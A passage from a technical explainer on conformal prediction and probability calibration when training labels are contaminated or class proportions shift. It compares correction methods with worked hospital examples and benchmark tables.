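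Sesia and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" variant that avoids this problem. It lowers the threshold if the estimated inflation exceeds the margin, and otherwise uses the ordinary threshold. This makes sense when ordinary sets already cover too much, but choosing the lower of two thresholds can reduce coverage somewhat, because either may be too low by chance. Their proof requires the true inflation to be at least m_k − (1 − α)/n_k at every threshold, where n_k is the number of cases with observed label k. Taken literally, this condition, which they call "not unrealistic", fails for any calibration set of useful size. With 100 cases, m_k is at least 0.06 and (1 − α)/n_k is only 0.009, so the condition requires positive inflation at every threshold, but inflation is zero at a threshold that admits every label.

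The support for the optimistic variant therefore comes from experiments. In simulations with four classes and up to 20% contamination, it kept its coverage and, with enough calibration cases, gave smaller sets than both the ordinary and cautious methods. More data did little to shrink the ordinary method's sets.

Another version works when the user knows only bounds on the error rates. It takes a confidence region for the entries of V, uses a cautious estimate of inflation, and widens the margin. In simulations with a true ε of 0.2 and 10,000 calibration cases, Sesia and colleagues fixed the upper bound at 0.2 and varied the lower one. Coverage stayed valid throughout, and the sets became smaller as the lower bound approached 0.2.

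They also compared this version with using an estimate of ε from a small sample that included correct labels. With two classes, using the estimate gave nearly the same sets as using the true value. The version with bounds clearly beat ordinary conformal prediction only when the clean sample was large. A user with clean labels could calibrate on them directly, but setting a reliable threshold for each of many classes takes far more clean labels than estimating one error rate.

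### One threshold and a smaller margin

A margin that depends on the rarest class is a serious obstacle when there are many classes. Bortolotti and colleagues reduce it by aiming for marginal coverage, which requires only one threshold and one estimate of inflation. They bound the sampling error of the overall estimate in one step, so the margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the size of the whole calibration set. If they had bounded the error separately for each class and added up the results, the rarest class would still have determined the margin.

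For uniform contamination, they put the margin at no more than √(π/(2n)), or 1.3 percentage points with 10,000 cases, regardless of the number of classes or ε. Leaving out ε seems too optimistic, because the estimate of true coverage divides by 1 − ε, which magnifies sampling error. Multiplying the margin by (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) would allow for this. With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.2, the margin would still be less than 2 points.

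For other error matrices, the margin can grow with the number of classes, but at worst roughly as √(log(Kn)/n). Bortolotti and colleagues offer an alternative that simulates how the estimation error behaves in large samples. This usually gives a smaller margin, especially when the errors are far from uniform, but the guarantee holds only as the sample size goes to infinity.

In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a similar correction for marginal coverage, called Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction. Like Sesia and colleagues, they work with the probability of the true label given the observed one, so they also need the true class proportions, unlike the methods that start from T. Penso and colleagues point out that all these corrections give essentially the same threshold for marginal coverage if we leave out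 the safety margin.

The margins differ a great deal. With K equally common classes and uniform contamination, Clarkson and colleagues' margin is approximately

[2ε/(1 − ε)] × √(πK/n),

which grows with the square root of K. The margin of Sesia and colleagues' marginal version grows a little faster, because the rarest class has at most n/K cases. Penso and colleagues' margin doesn't depend on K:

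[(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)] × √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

Its guarantee holds for a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, on four image datasets for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.001.

| Dataset | Classes | Calibration images | Penso and colleagues | Clarkson and colleagues | Sesia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
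| TinyImageNet | 200 | 5,000 | 4.3 | 17.6 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 1.9 | 17.7 | 46.6 |

With a 90% target, any margin above 10 points forces every set to contain every label. The two larger margins guarantee coverage only on average over calibration sets, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds for 99.9% of them. Their size therefore reflects loose proofs more than extra protection. But the advantage of Penso and colleagues' method is limited to uniform contamination. For a general T, they say that none of the margins they compared is effective.

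### Results with simulated errors

Penso and colleagues tested the corrections on these four datasets by adding uniform contamination with ε = 0.2 to the calibration labels. They repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits. The next table gives the average number of labels per prediction set when the score is one minus the predicted probability.

| Dataset | Calibration on correct labels | No correction | Corrected, no margin | Corrected, with Penso and colleagues' margin |
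|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.8 | 98.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet | 3.6 | 501.3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Averages below 1 mean that some sets are empty. Without a correction, the sets contain about half of all the labels, as the earlier formula K(1 − α/ε) predicts, and cover nearly 100% of the true labels. The correction removes almost all of this excess. On CIFAR-100, by comparison, Clarkson and colleagues' margin produced sets averaging 11.1 labels, and Sesia and colleagues' margin put all 100 labels in every set.

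Penso and colleagues conclude that the margins are overly cautious, because the corrected sets reached the 90% coverage target without them. Average coverage without a margin was within about 0.1 points of the target on three of the datasets, but it was 89.3% on TinyImageNet. That shortfall is small but consistent across scores, so a user who needs a firm guarantee should keep some margin. In these experiments, the margin raised coverage to between 92% and 96%.

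The benefit of the correction also depends on the classifier. Clarkson and colleagues simulated five overlapping classes with ε = 0.2 in both the training and calibration labels. The correction cut the average prediction set from 2.7 labels to 1.5 for a neural network, but only from 3.5 to 3.1 for logistic regression on the same data. A weak classifier needs large sets even without contamination, so contamination adds less to them.

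The gain from correction can be small even when the error rates are known exactly. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) tested Clarkson and colleagues' correction on a California census task with simulated label errors. At a contamination level of 0.2, the correction reduced coverage from 93.1% to 90.7%, closer to the target, but the average set shrank only from 1.54 labels to 1.47. In the same experiments, Sesia and colleagues' method raised coverage of the worst-covered class at all three contamination levels and gave smaller sets at the two higher ones.

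### Results with real annotators

Real annotators are a harder test because they tend to confuse similar classes and make more mistakes on difficult images. Clarkson and colleagues used CIFAR-10N, in which three crowd workers labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a new classifier for each version of the labels and calibrated it on 10,000 images. For the last row of the table, they chose a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one.

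| Labels | Wrong labels | Coverage, uncorrected | Size, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9% | 94.0% | 2.00 | 89.9% | 1.55 |
| First worker | 17% | 97.3% | 3.00 | 90.2% | 1.67 |
| Worst label | 40% | 99.0% | 5.47 | 91.7% | 2.19 |

With correct labels throughout, the sets averaged 1.51 labels. The corrected sets came close to this size except in the last row, where the classifier had also trained on labels that were 40% wrong. Coverage stayed near 90% even though nobody had designed the errors to fit the model. But the error rates came from comparing labels with this dataset's own reference labels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user has to take the rates from elsewhere or guess them.

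Sesia and colleagues made a cruder assumption on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per photograph. They drew one label per image, which was wrong 4.6% of the time, and treated the errors as uniform, even though people are more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. With between 500 and 9,500 calibration images, the corrected sets still had valid marginal coverage, and they shrank as the calibration set grew. Estimating ε with the help of a small clean sample also worked. But errors were rare in this dataset, so a wrong assumption about them could have little effect.

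Bortolotti and colleagues repeated this comparison and added the version with separate thresholds for each class. With fewer than 1,000 calibration images, aiming for marginal coverage gave much smaller sets than using separate thresholds. With nearly 10,000, the sets with the stronger per-class guarantee were only modestly larger.

They also used BigEarthNet, a collection of satellite images with land-cover labels that other researchers later refined. They treated the refined labels as true and grouped them into six classes, the most common making up 69% of images and the rarest 0.1%. Most errors involved farmland or mixed land that the original dataset recorded as urban. As the calibration set grew, the marginal correction again gave valid coverage and slightly smaller sets than the ordinary method, with both averaging roughly 1.3 labels. Sets built with a separate threshold for each class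 were much larger because the rarest class had so few calibration images.

Bortolotti and colleagues suggest reusing the error matrix from BigEarthNet on other satellite datasets whose labels come from the same land-cover database. This is possible because estimating T requires only pairs of true and observed labels, not the images.

Another approach is to repair the labels before calibrating. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reports a method that cut the error rate in CIFAR-10H labels from 4.6% to below 0.9%. Prediction sets calibrated on the cleaned labels were smaller than those calibrated on the original labels at every calibration size, and still covered more than 90% of true labels. Like LWCal, cleaning in general can mistake correct labels on difficult cases for errors, and removing those cases would make the threshold too low.

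### Labels randomised for privacy

Penso, Goldberger and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy*, apply the uniform correction to deliberately randomised labels, which fit its assumptions exactly. Each person randomises their own label before sending it, so the organisation that calibrates the classifier never receives the true one. If R is the privacy limit from the previous section, the most by which a recorded label can favour one true class over another, then

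ε = K/(K − 1 + R).

Protecting privacy requires many more people when there are many classes. With R = 4, ε is 0.4 for two classes, 0.77 for ten and 0.97 for a hundred. Reducing the safety margin to 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence would take about 9,000 people with two classes, 98,000 with ten and 7.6 million with a hundred.

The second method randomises an answer about the score instead of randomising the label. The organisation sends people the classifier, and each person computes the score of their own true label. It then asks one group whether their scores are below a proposed threshold, and each person randomises their yes-or-no answer. With R = 4, a person gives the true answer with probability 0.8. If 90% of scores are below the threshold, 74% of the answers will be yes (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74). The organisation adjusts the threshold and asks a new group each time, until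 about 74% say yes.

The noise in these answers doesn't depend on the number of classes, and people keep their features private as well as their labels. But every participant must be able to run the classifier, and each step of the search uses only a fraction of the participants. Randomising labels is simpler when there are few classes or when the organisation doesn't want to share its model.

### When the error matrix is wrong

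All the corrections except this second privacy method assume that label errors depend only on the true class, that the error matrix is correct and invertible, and that the calibration cases come from the same population as the new ones.

Overestimating the contamination rate ε lowers coverage, while underestimating it makes the prediction sets larger. In the example with 100 classes and a true ε of 0.2, if the user assumes 0.25, the method uses the 67.7% quantile of the observed scores instead of the 72.6% quantile, and coverage of the true labels falls to about 85%. If the user assumes 0.1, the sets have to average at least 10 labels instead of 3, and they cover nearly all the true labels. When ε is uncertain and coverage matters more than set size, an estimate at the low end of the plausible range is therefore safer.

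Errors that depend on the features can be more damaging. In the earlier example, annotators catch positives only at high scores. Suppose the hospital wants 80% coverage. At a threshold of 0.143, patients with low scores get {negative}, those with high scores get {positive}, and those with mid scores get an empty set. These sets contain the true label for 60% of patients. But 20% of patients are observed positives with "positive" in their set, and 35% are observed negatives with "negative" in theirs, so the estimated coverage is 2.5 × 0.2 + 0.35 = 85%. The hospital would accept the threshold, and its true coverage would be 20 points below the target. Ordinary conformal prediction would have done better. Only 55% of the observed labels are in the sets at this threshold, so it would have raised the threshold to 0.5 and covered 90% of the true labels.

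The estimated coverage at a threshold of 0.5 is 115%, an impossible value that reveals a violated assumption. As with corrected probabilities, milder violations would give believable numbers. Using separate error rates for each score group wouldn't help in this example, because the annotators record no positives among patients with low or mid scores, and the matrices for those groups therefore have no inverse.

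Penso and colleagues note that their method doesn't cover the more general problem of feature-dependent errors. The results on CIFAR-10N suggest that moderate violations may do little harm, but they come from one dataset with ten fairly distinct classes. Where annotators may be missing the subtle cases of a disease, the hospital should check the corrected sets against a random sample of correctly labelled patients. If the true coverage is 90%, a sample of 200 patients gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a shortfall of 20 points.

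## Telling the two apart, and what to do when both are present

In the running example, 20% of the new labels are positive, either because prevalence fell or because annotators missed positives. The patients' scores can separate these two explanations. If prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, the scores split 50% low, 30% mid and 20% high. If annotators missed 60% of positives, the patients are the same as before, so their scores still split 35% low, 30% mid and 35% high. But other changes can produce the same scores, and the two problems can occur together.

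### What unlabelled cases can show

Lipton and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The analyst runs the classifier on source and target cases, then uses a standard two-sample test to check whether its predictions have the same distribution in both. Under the label shift assumption, and provided the confusion matrix is invertible, the distributions match if and only if the class proportions are unchanged. This is because the BBSE equations then have only one solution, and if the predicted shares haven't changed, that solution is a weight of 1 for every class.

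In the running example, the rule "positive if the score is high" flags 35% of source patients. With 200 patients from each population and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would detect a fall to 20% about nine times in ten. Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST after removing some of the fives from the source images. With no fives removed, the false-alarm rate was correct. With half removed, the test detected the change more often than a leading method that compares the images directly, and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels. Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting a classifier only when the test finds a shift, because an unnecessary correction can make it worse.

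The test can't detect contamination because it doesn't use labels. Once the classifier is fixed, its output for a patient doesn't depend on what the annotators record. The test therefore still works when the source labels are wrong, although the BBSE estimate doesn't.

A significant result means the features have changed, but not necessarily because of label shift. Suppose a publicity campaign brings in healthier people, so that the scores split 50%, 30% and 20%, but patients with a given score are as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift). Prevalence is now 39%, and the classifier's probabilities are still correct. But BBSE would estimate prevalence at 20%, and the correction would lower the high-score probability from 0.857 to 0.6.

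*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) sets out what can be concluded under each assumption. If the distribution of features within each class is fixed, a change in the overall feature distribution implies a change in class proportions. If the overall feature distribution is fixed, any change must be in the probability of a label given the features. In the running example, an unchanged distribution of scores with fewer positive labels would point to the second kind of change. The cause could be the annotators or a real change in who is ill at each score.

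Labels from both datasets allow a fuller comparison. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) trains one model to predict which dataset a case came from using only the features, and another using both the features and the label. The first model's success measures how much the features differ between the datasets. The improvement from adding the label measures the difference that the features can't explain. The two measures add up to between 0 and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2).

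Comparing the source with the new batch in the running example would ideally give these values:

| Explanation | Difference visible in the scores | Further difference visible with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence fell | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Annotators missed positives | 0 | 0.070 |

In tests on 202 pairs of datasets, Oda's measure perfectly separated changes in the labels given the features from changes in the features alone. Two measures that used only features always ranked them in the wrong order. However, Oda's method compares labels as recorded, so if the same annotators had missed 60% of positives in both datasets and nothing else had changed, both values would be zero.

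### Applying the wrong correction

Suppose the annotators missed positives, but the hospital thinks prevalence fell. It takes the 20% share of positive labels as the new prevalence, which gives weights of 0.4 for positives and 1.6 for negatives. The label-shift correction changes the classifier's probabilities from 0.143, 0.5 and 0.857 to 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6. The original probabilities were right, so the correction raises the ECE from zero to 0.22.

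The new probabilities don't fit the labels, although they look reasonable. They average 28%, but only 20% of labels are positive. Only 34% of high-score patients have a positive label, compared with the 60% that the correction predicts. The hospital could have avoided the mistake by estimating the weights from the scores. Since 35% of patients still have high scores, BBSE gives a prevalence of 50% and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

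Now suppose prevalence really fell and the labels are correct, but the hospital thinks its annotators missed 60% of positives. The observed frequencies of 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6 are already right. The contamination correction divides them by 0.4, which gives 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. A probability of 1.5 is impossible, so the hospital's explanation must be wrong. The correction for prediction sets also produces an impossible value, estimating coverage at a threshold of 0.5 as 105%.

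This warning appears only when prevalence falls far enough. In this example, the corrected probability exceeds 1 only if prevalence falls below 40%. If prevalence had fallen from 50% to 45%, the hospital would conclude that annotators catch 90% of positives, and the correction would give a high-score probability of 0.92 when the true probability was 0.83.

Using a covariate-shift correction for label shift also causes errors. In Han and colleagues' simulation of pure label shift, separate thresholds for each class, set on source data, worked well. Thresholds weighted by how common each case's features were in the target data covered only 80% to 87% of the worst-covered class instead of the intended 90%, depending on the number of classes and the conformal score.

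### Label shift with contaminated source labels

Suppose the annotators missed 60% of positives in the source data, and prevalence then fell from 50% to 20%. BBSE now tabulates predictions against recorded labels. If errors depend only on the true class, this table is CT instead of C, the table for true labels. BBSE therefore returns weights w̃ that satisfy CTw̃ = u, while the true weights satisfy Cw = u. Cancelling C gives

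Tw̃ = w, or w̃ = T⁻¹w.

Yu and colleagues prove the same relation for methods that match the whole distribution of features, not just the predicted classes. In the running example, the true weights are 0.4 for positives and 1.6 for negatives. The equations are

0.4 w̃(1) + 0.6 w̃(0) = 0.4

w̃(0) = 1.6,

so w̃(1) = −1.4. Positives make up 20% of the recorded source labels, and BBSE estimates the new prevalence as −1.4 × 20% = −28%.

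The result is negative because only 20% of target patients have high scores, which is lower than any mixture of the two recorded groups could produce. High scores occur in 60% of recorded positives and 28.75% of recorded negatives. The rate among recorded negatives is that high because they include so many missed positives.

Setting negative weights to zero, as Lipton and colleagues do when they retrain a classifier, would hide this warning. The hospital would then give every patient a zero probability of disease. Maximum likelihood would also give an estimate of 0%, because it can't produce a negative proportion.

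If prevalence fell by less, the error would be hard to notice even without clipping. In this example, the BBSE estimate is 1.6q − 0.6, where q is the true prevalence. When q is 40%, the estimate is 4%, which is plausible. Comparing reweighted source features with target features wouldn't reveal the error, because the wrong weights reproduce the target scores exactly.

If prevalence stayed at 50%, the true weights would both be 1. BBSE would also return weights of 1, because each row of T sums to one, and would correctly indicate no shift. But it would then multiply those weights by the recorded source proportions and estimate the prevalence at 20%. This error disappears when the recorded proportions are correct, for example when the classes are balanced and have equal error rates.

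Yu and colleagues observed this pattern in simulations with two balanced source classes, 40% of labels flipped, and target prevalence varied from 10% to 90%. A method that ignored contamination was accurate only when the target proportions matched the source's or when nearly all target cases belonged to one class. This follows from the formula for w̃, which here puts the uncorrected estimate five times as far from 50% as the true prevalence. A method that keeps its estimates between 0% and 100% would therefore report one of those extremes whenever the true prevalence was below 40% or above 60%. Yu and colleagues' own method, which uses T, stayed close to the true proportions throughout.

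### Correcting for both

To correct the probabilities, the hospital should deal with contamination first and label shift second:

1. Estimate T for the source labels, for example from repeated labels or a definitive test.
2. Recover the true source proportions p from the recorded proportions p̃, using p̃ = pT. Here, 20%/0.4 = 50%.
3. Run BBSE with the recorded labels, without clipping negative weights, and calculate w = Tw̃. For positives, this gives 0.4 × (−1.4) + 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.4. If sampling error makes any of these final weights negative, clip them now.
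4. Correct the source probabilities for contamination.
5. Multiply the results by w and rescale them to sum to one.

The order of the last two steps matters because the class weights apply to true classes and can't be used on probabilities of recorded ones. If the source probabilities match the recorded labels, they are 0.057, 0.2 and 0.343. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.143, 0.5 and 0.857, and reweighting turns these into the correct 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6. Reweighting first and then dividing by 0.4 gives 0.04, 0.15 and 0.29.

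Prediction sets can follow the same order. Sesia and colleagues' thresholds for each true class need no weights, because label shift doesn't change the coverage within a class. With a single threshold, the hospital can estimate, for each class, the share of all source cases that truly belong to it and have it in their prediction set. Multiplying each share by its class weight and adding the results gives the target coverage. At a threshold of 0.5 in the running example, both shares are 45%, so target coverage is 0.4 × 0.45 + 1.6 × 0.45 = 90%.

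The result can be very sensitive to errors in T. In this example, the corrected prevalence is 0.32/b − 0.6, where b is the share of positives that annotators catch. The true b of 0.4 gives 20%, but 0.35 gives 31% and 0.45 gives 11%. An error of that size is typical when b is estimated from a definitive test on 200 source patients. Testing 200 target patients instead would measure the new prevalence directly, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the hospital can carefully test only one sample, it is usually better to test target patients.

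### Yu and colleagues' method

Yu and colleagues address a harder problem, in which the features within each class can also change. They assume that some transformation of the features removes this change. Their method, Denoising Conditional Invariant Components (DCIC), finds the transformation and the target proportions together, by making the reweighted source features resemble the unlabelled target features as closely as possible. T connects the true target proportions to the weights on the recorded labels, as in the procedure above.

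In their final step, they train a classifier on reweighted source cases. The weight for each class is the proportion of target cases that the source annotators would have assigned to it, divided by the proportion of source cases that they did assign to it.

This step incorrectly assumes that cases recorded as one class have the same distribution of features in the source and the target. When prevalence falls from 50% to 20%, missed positives drop from 37.5% of the recorded negatives to 13%, so that group's typical scores change. In the running example, the step would give probabilities of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.38 instead of the correct 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6, even if T and the target proportions were right.

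DCIC still improved accuracy in their experiments. They transferred classifiers between MNIST and USPS, two handwritten-digit datasets, with 40% of the source labels wrong and different class proportions in each dataset. The table gives the accuracy on the target. All the final classifiers allowed for wrong labels in training, so the comparison tests whether the transfer step should also allow for them.

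| Transfer step | Error matrix | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores contamination | True | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Ignores contamination | Estimated | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| DCIC | True | 69.9% | 68.8% |
| DCIC | Estimated | 68.5% | 66.8% |

They also tested the method on predicting a person's indoor location from WiFi signals. When the data came from different times, DCIC placed 2 to 6 percentage points more cases within three metres of the true position than the version that ignored contamination. The gain was 2 to 17 points when the data came from different devices, though those results varied a lot between runs. None of these experiments measured calibration, and the mistake in the final step could harm it even when accuracy improves.

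### Reusing the error rates in a new population

T can carry over to a population with different class proportions, but M can't, because it depends on them.

Suppose the same annotators label the target patients after prevalence has fallen to 20%. They catch 40% of positives, so 8% of the labels are positive. Dividing by 0.4 gives the correct prevalence of 20%. If the hospital reused M from the source instead, it would assume that 37.5% of the recorded negatives were ill and estimate the prevalence as 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.375 = 42.5%.

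A user who knows M can convert it to T with a formula that Sesia and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule:

T(i, j) = M(j, i) × P(Ỹ = j)/P(Y = i).

In the source data, 37.5% of patients labelled negative are actually ill, 80% of labels are negative and half of all patients are ill. The miss rate is therefore 0.375 × 0.8/0.5 = 60%. The user can then calculate M for the new proportions. This works only if the annotators behave as before and their errors depend only on the true class. If they miss mild cases more often than severe ones and the disease becomes milder, the average miss rate will rise even though their habits haven't changed.

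### What target labels add

All the corrections so far assume some link between the source and the target. Han and colleagues prove that without one, even unlimited unlabelled target data isn't enough, in general, to identify efficient thresholds for every class.

To illustrate their proof, suppose 50 of every 100 target patients have low scores, 30 mid and 20 high. In one possible population, 10 of the high-score patients are ill and nobody else is. In another, the same 10 are ill and so are all 50 low-score patients. The scores are identical in both, so a method without target labels must produce the same prediction sets for both. To cover 90% of ill patients in the second population, it must include "positive" in the sets of at least 44 low-score patients. In the first population, those 44 labels are unnecessary.

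The theorem doesn't apply if label shift or covariate shift is known to hold, because either assumption can rule out one of the two populations. Real shifts may satisfy neither assumption. Han and colleagues calibrated sets for recognising actions with one type of motion sensor and used them with another. With a separate source threshold for each class, overall coverage was only 49% against a 90% target, and coverage of the worst class was almost zero. When they moved from clip art to photographs of household objects, the same approach raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. They note that the source thresholds alone aren't enough to predict which result will occur.

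If the hospital has correct target labels, it can set the thresholds directly. Han and colleagues show that, when the score distributions are well behaved, a number of labels per class proportional to log(K)/ε² is enough to bring every class's threshold within ε of the ideal one. They also prove that no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving ε takes about four times as many labels.

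A finite threshold takes fewer labels than an accurate one. With two classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence that both thresholds are valid, the procedure needs 42 labelled cases per class. At a prevalence of 20%, finding 42 positives would mean testing about 210 random patients on average. Class imbalance can greatly increase the number of cases that must be labelled. In a simulation with 345 classes, the procedure needed 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling 31,395 random cases still left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

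The 95% guarantee also makes the sets larger. In an experiment with 60 types of action, its thresholds were finite only from 74 labels per class. With 79 labels, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class thresholds based on the same target labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large. The ordinary thresholds needed about 42 target labels per class to match the source thresholds' average coverage of the worst-covered tenth of classes. The source thresholds used about 334 labels per class, so replacing a large source sample with a very small target one can reduce coverage.

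### What a small, careful sample settles

The scores and recorded labels together can still leave the cause uncertain. In the earlier case, prevalence stayed at 50% but the disease became milder. If annotators catch 10% of the ill patients with low scores, 40% of those with mid scores and 80% of those with high scores, 1,000 patients would give the counts in the table.

| | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
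| Patients who are ill | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Positive labels | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Negative labels | 480 | 240 | 80 |

The recorded labels are the same as if prevalence had fallen to 20% and every label were correct. No test based on the scores and these labels can distinguish the two situations, regardless of the number of patients. But the risk for a low-score patient is 4% in one case and 40% in the other.

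A definitive test on 30 randomly chosen patients would usually settle which is true. On average, 6 would be ill if prevalence had fallen and 15 if it hadn't. Concluding that prevalence had fallen if 10 or fewer were ill, and that it hadn't otherwise, would give the wrong answer at most 5% of the time in either case.

A sample of about 200 target patients with definitive results can be used for three checks if ordinary annotators have also labelled them. The share who are ill gives the new prevalence. Comparing the ill patients' scores with those in the source data shows whether the disease looks different from before, provided the source labels are reliable enough. Comparing the annotators' labels with the definitive results gives their error rates. If prevalence is 20%, the sample will contain only about 40 positives, so the estimated share that annotators catch has a standard error of up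 to 8 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a 60% miss rate but not for a good correction.

If each definitive label is expensive, the hospital can collect them in batches and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary significance test after each batch would produce too many false alarms. Tenzer and colleagues designed a test that avoids this. After each batch, it trains a model on the new labels, predicts labels for a larger group of unlabelled cases, and compares these predictions with predictions for data simulated assuming no change. The test multiplies the evidence from successive batches and limits the overall false-alarm rate no matter when the user stops, even if the model is inaccurate. This guarantee requires an accurate description of the unchanged population. The user can test for a change in class proportions or in the labels given the features,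 but has to assume which kind of change is possible.

The careful sample should be drawn at random from all target patients. In the running example, every positive label is correct, so a hospital that rechecked only the positive labels because there are fewer of them would find no errors, even though the annotators had missed 60% of the patients who were ill.
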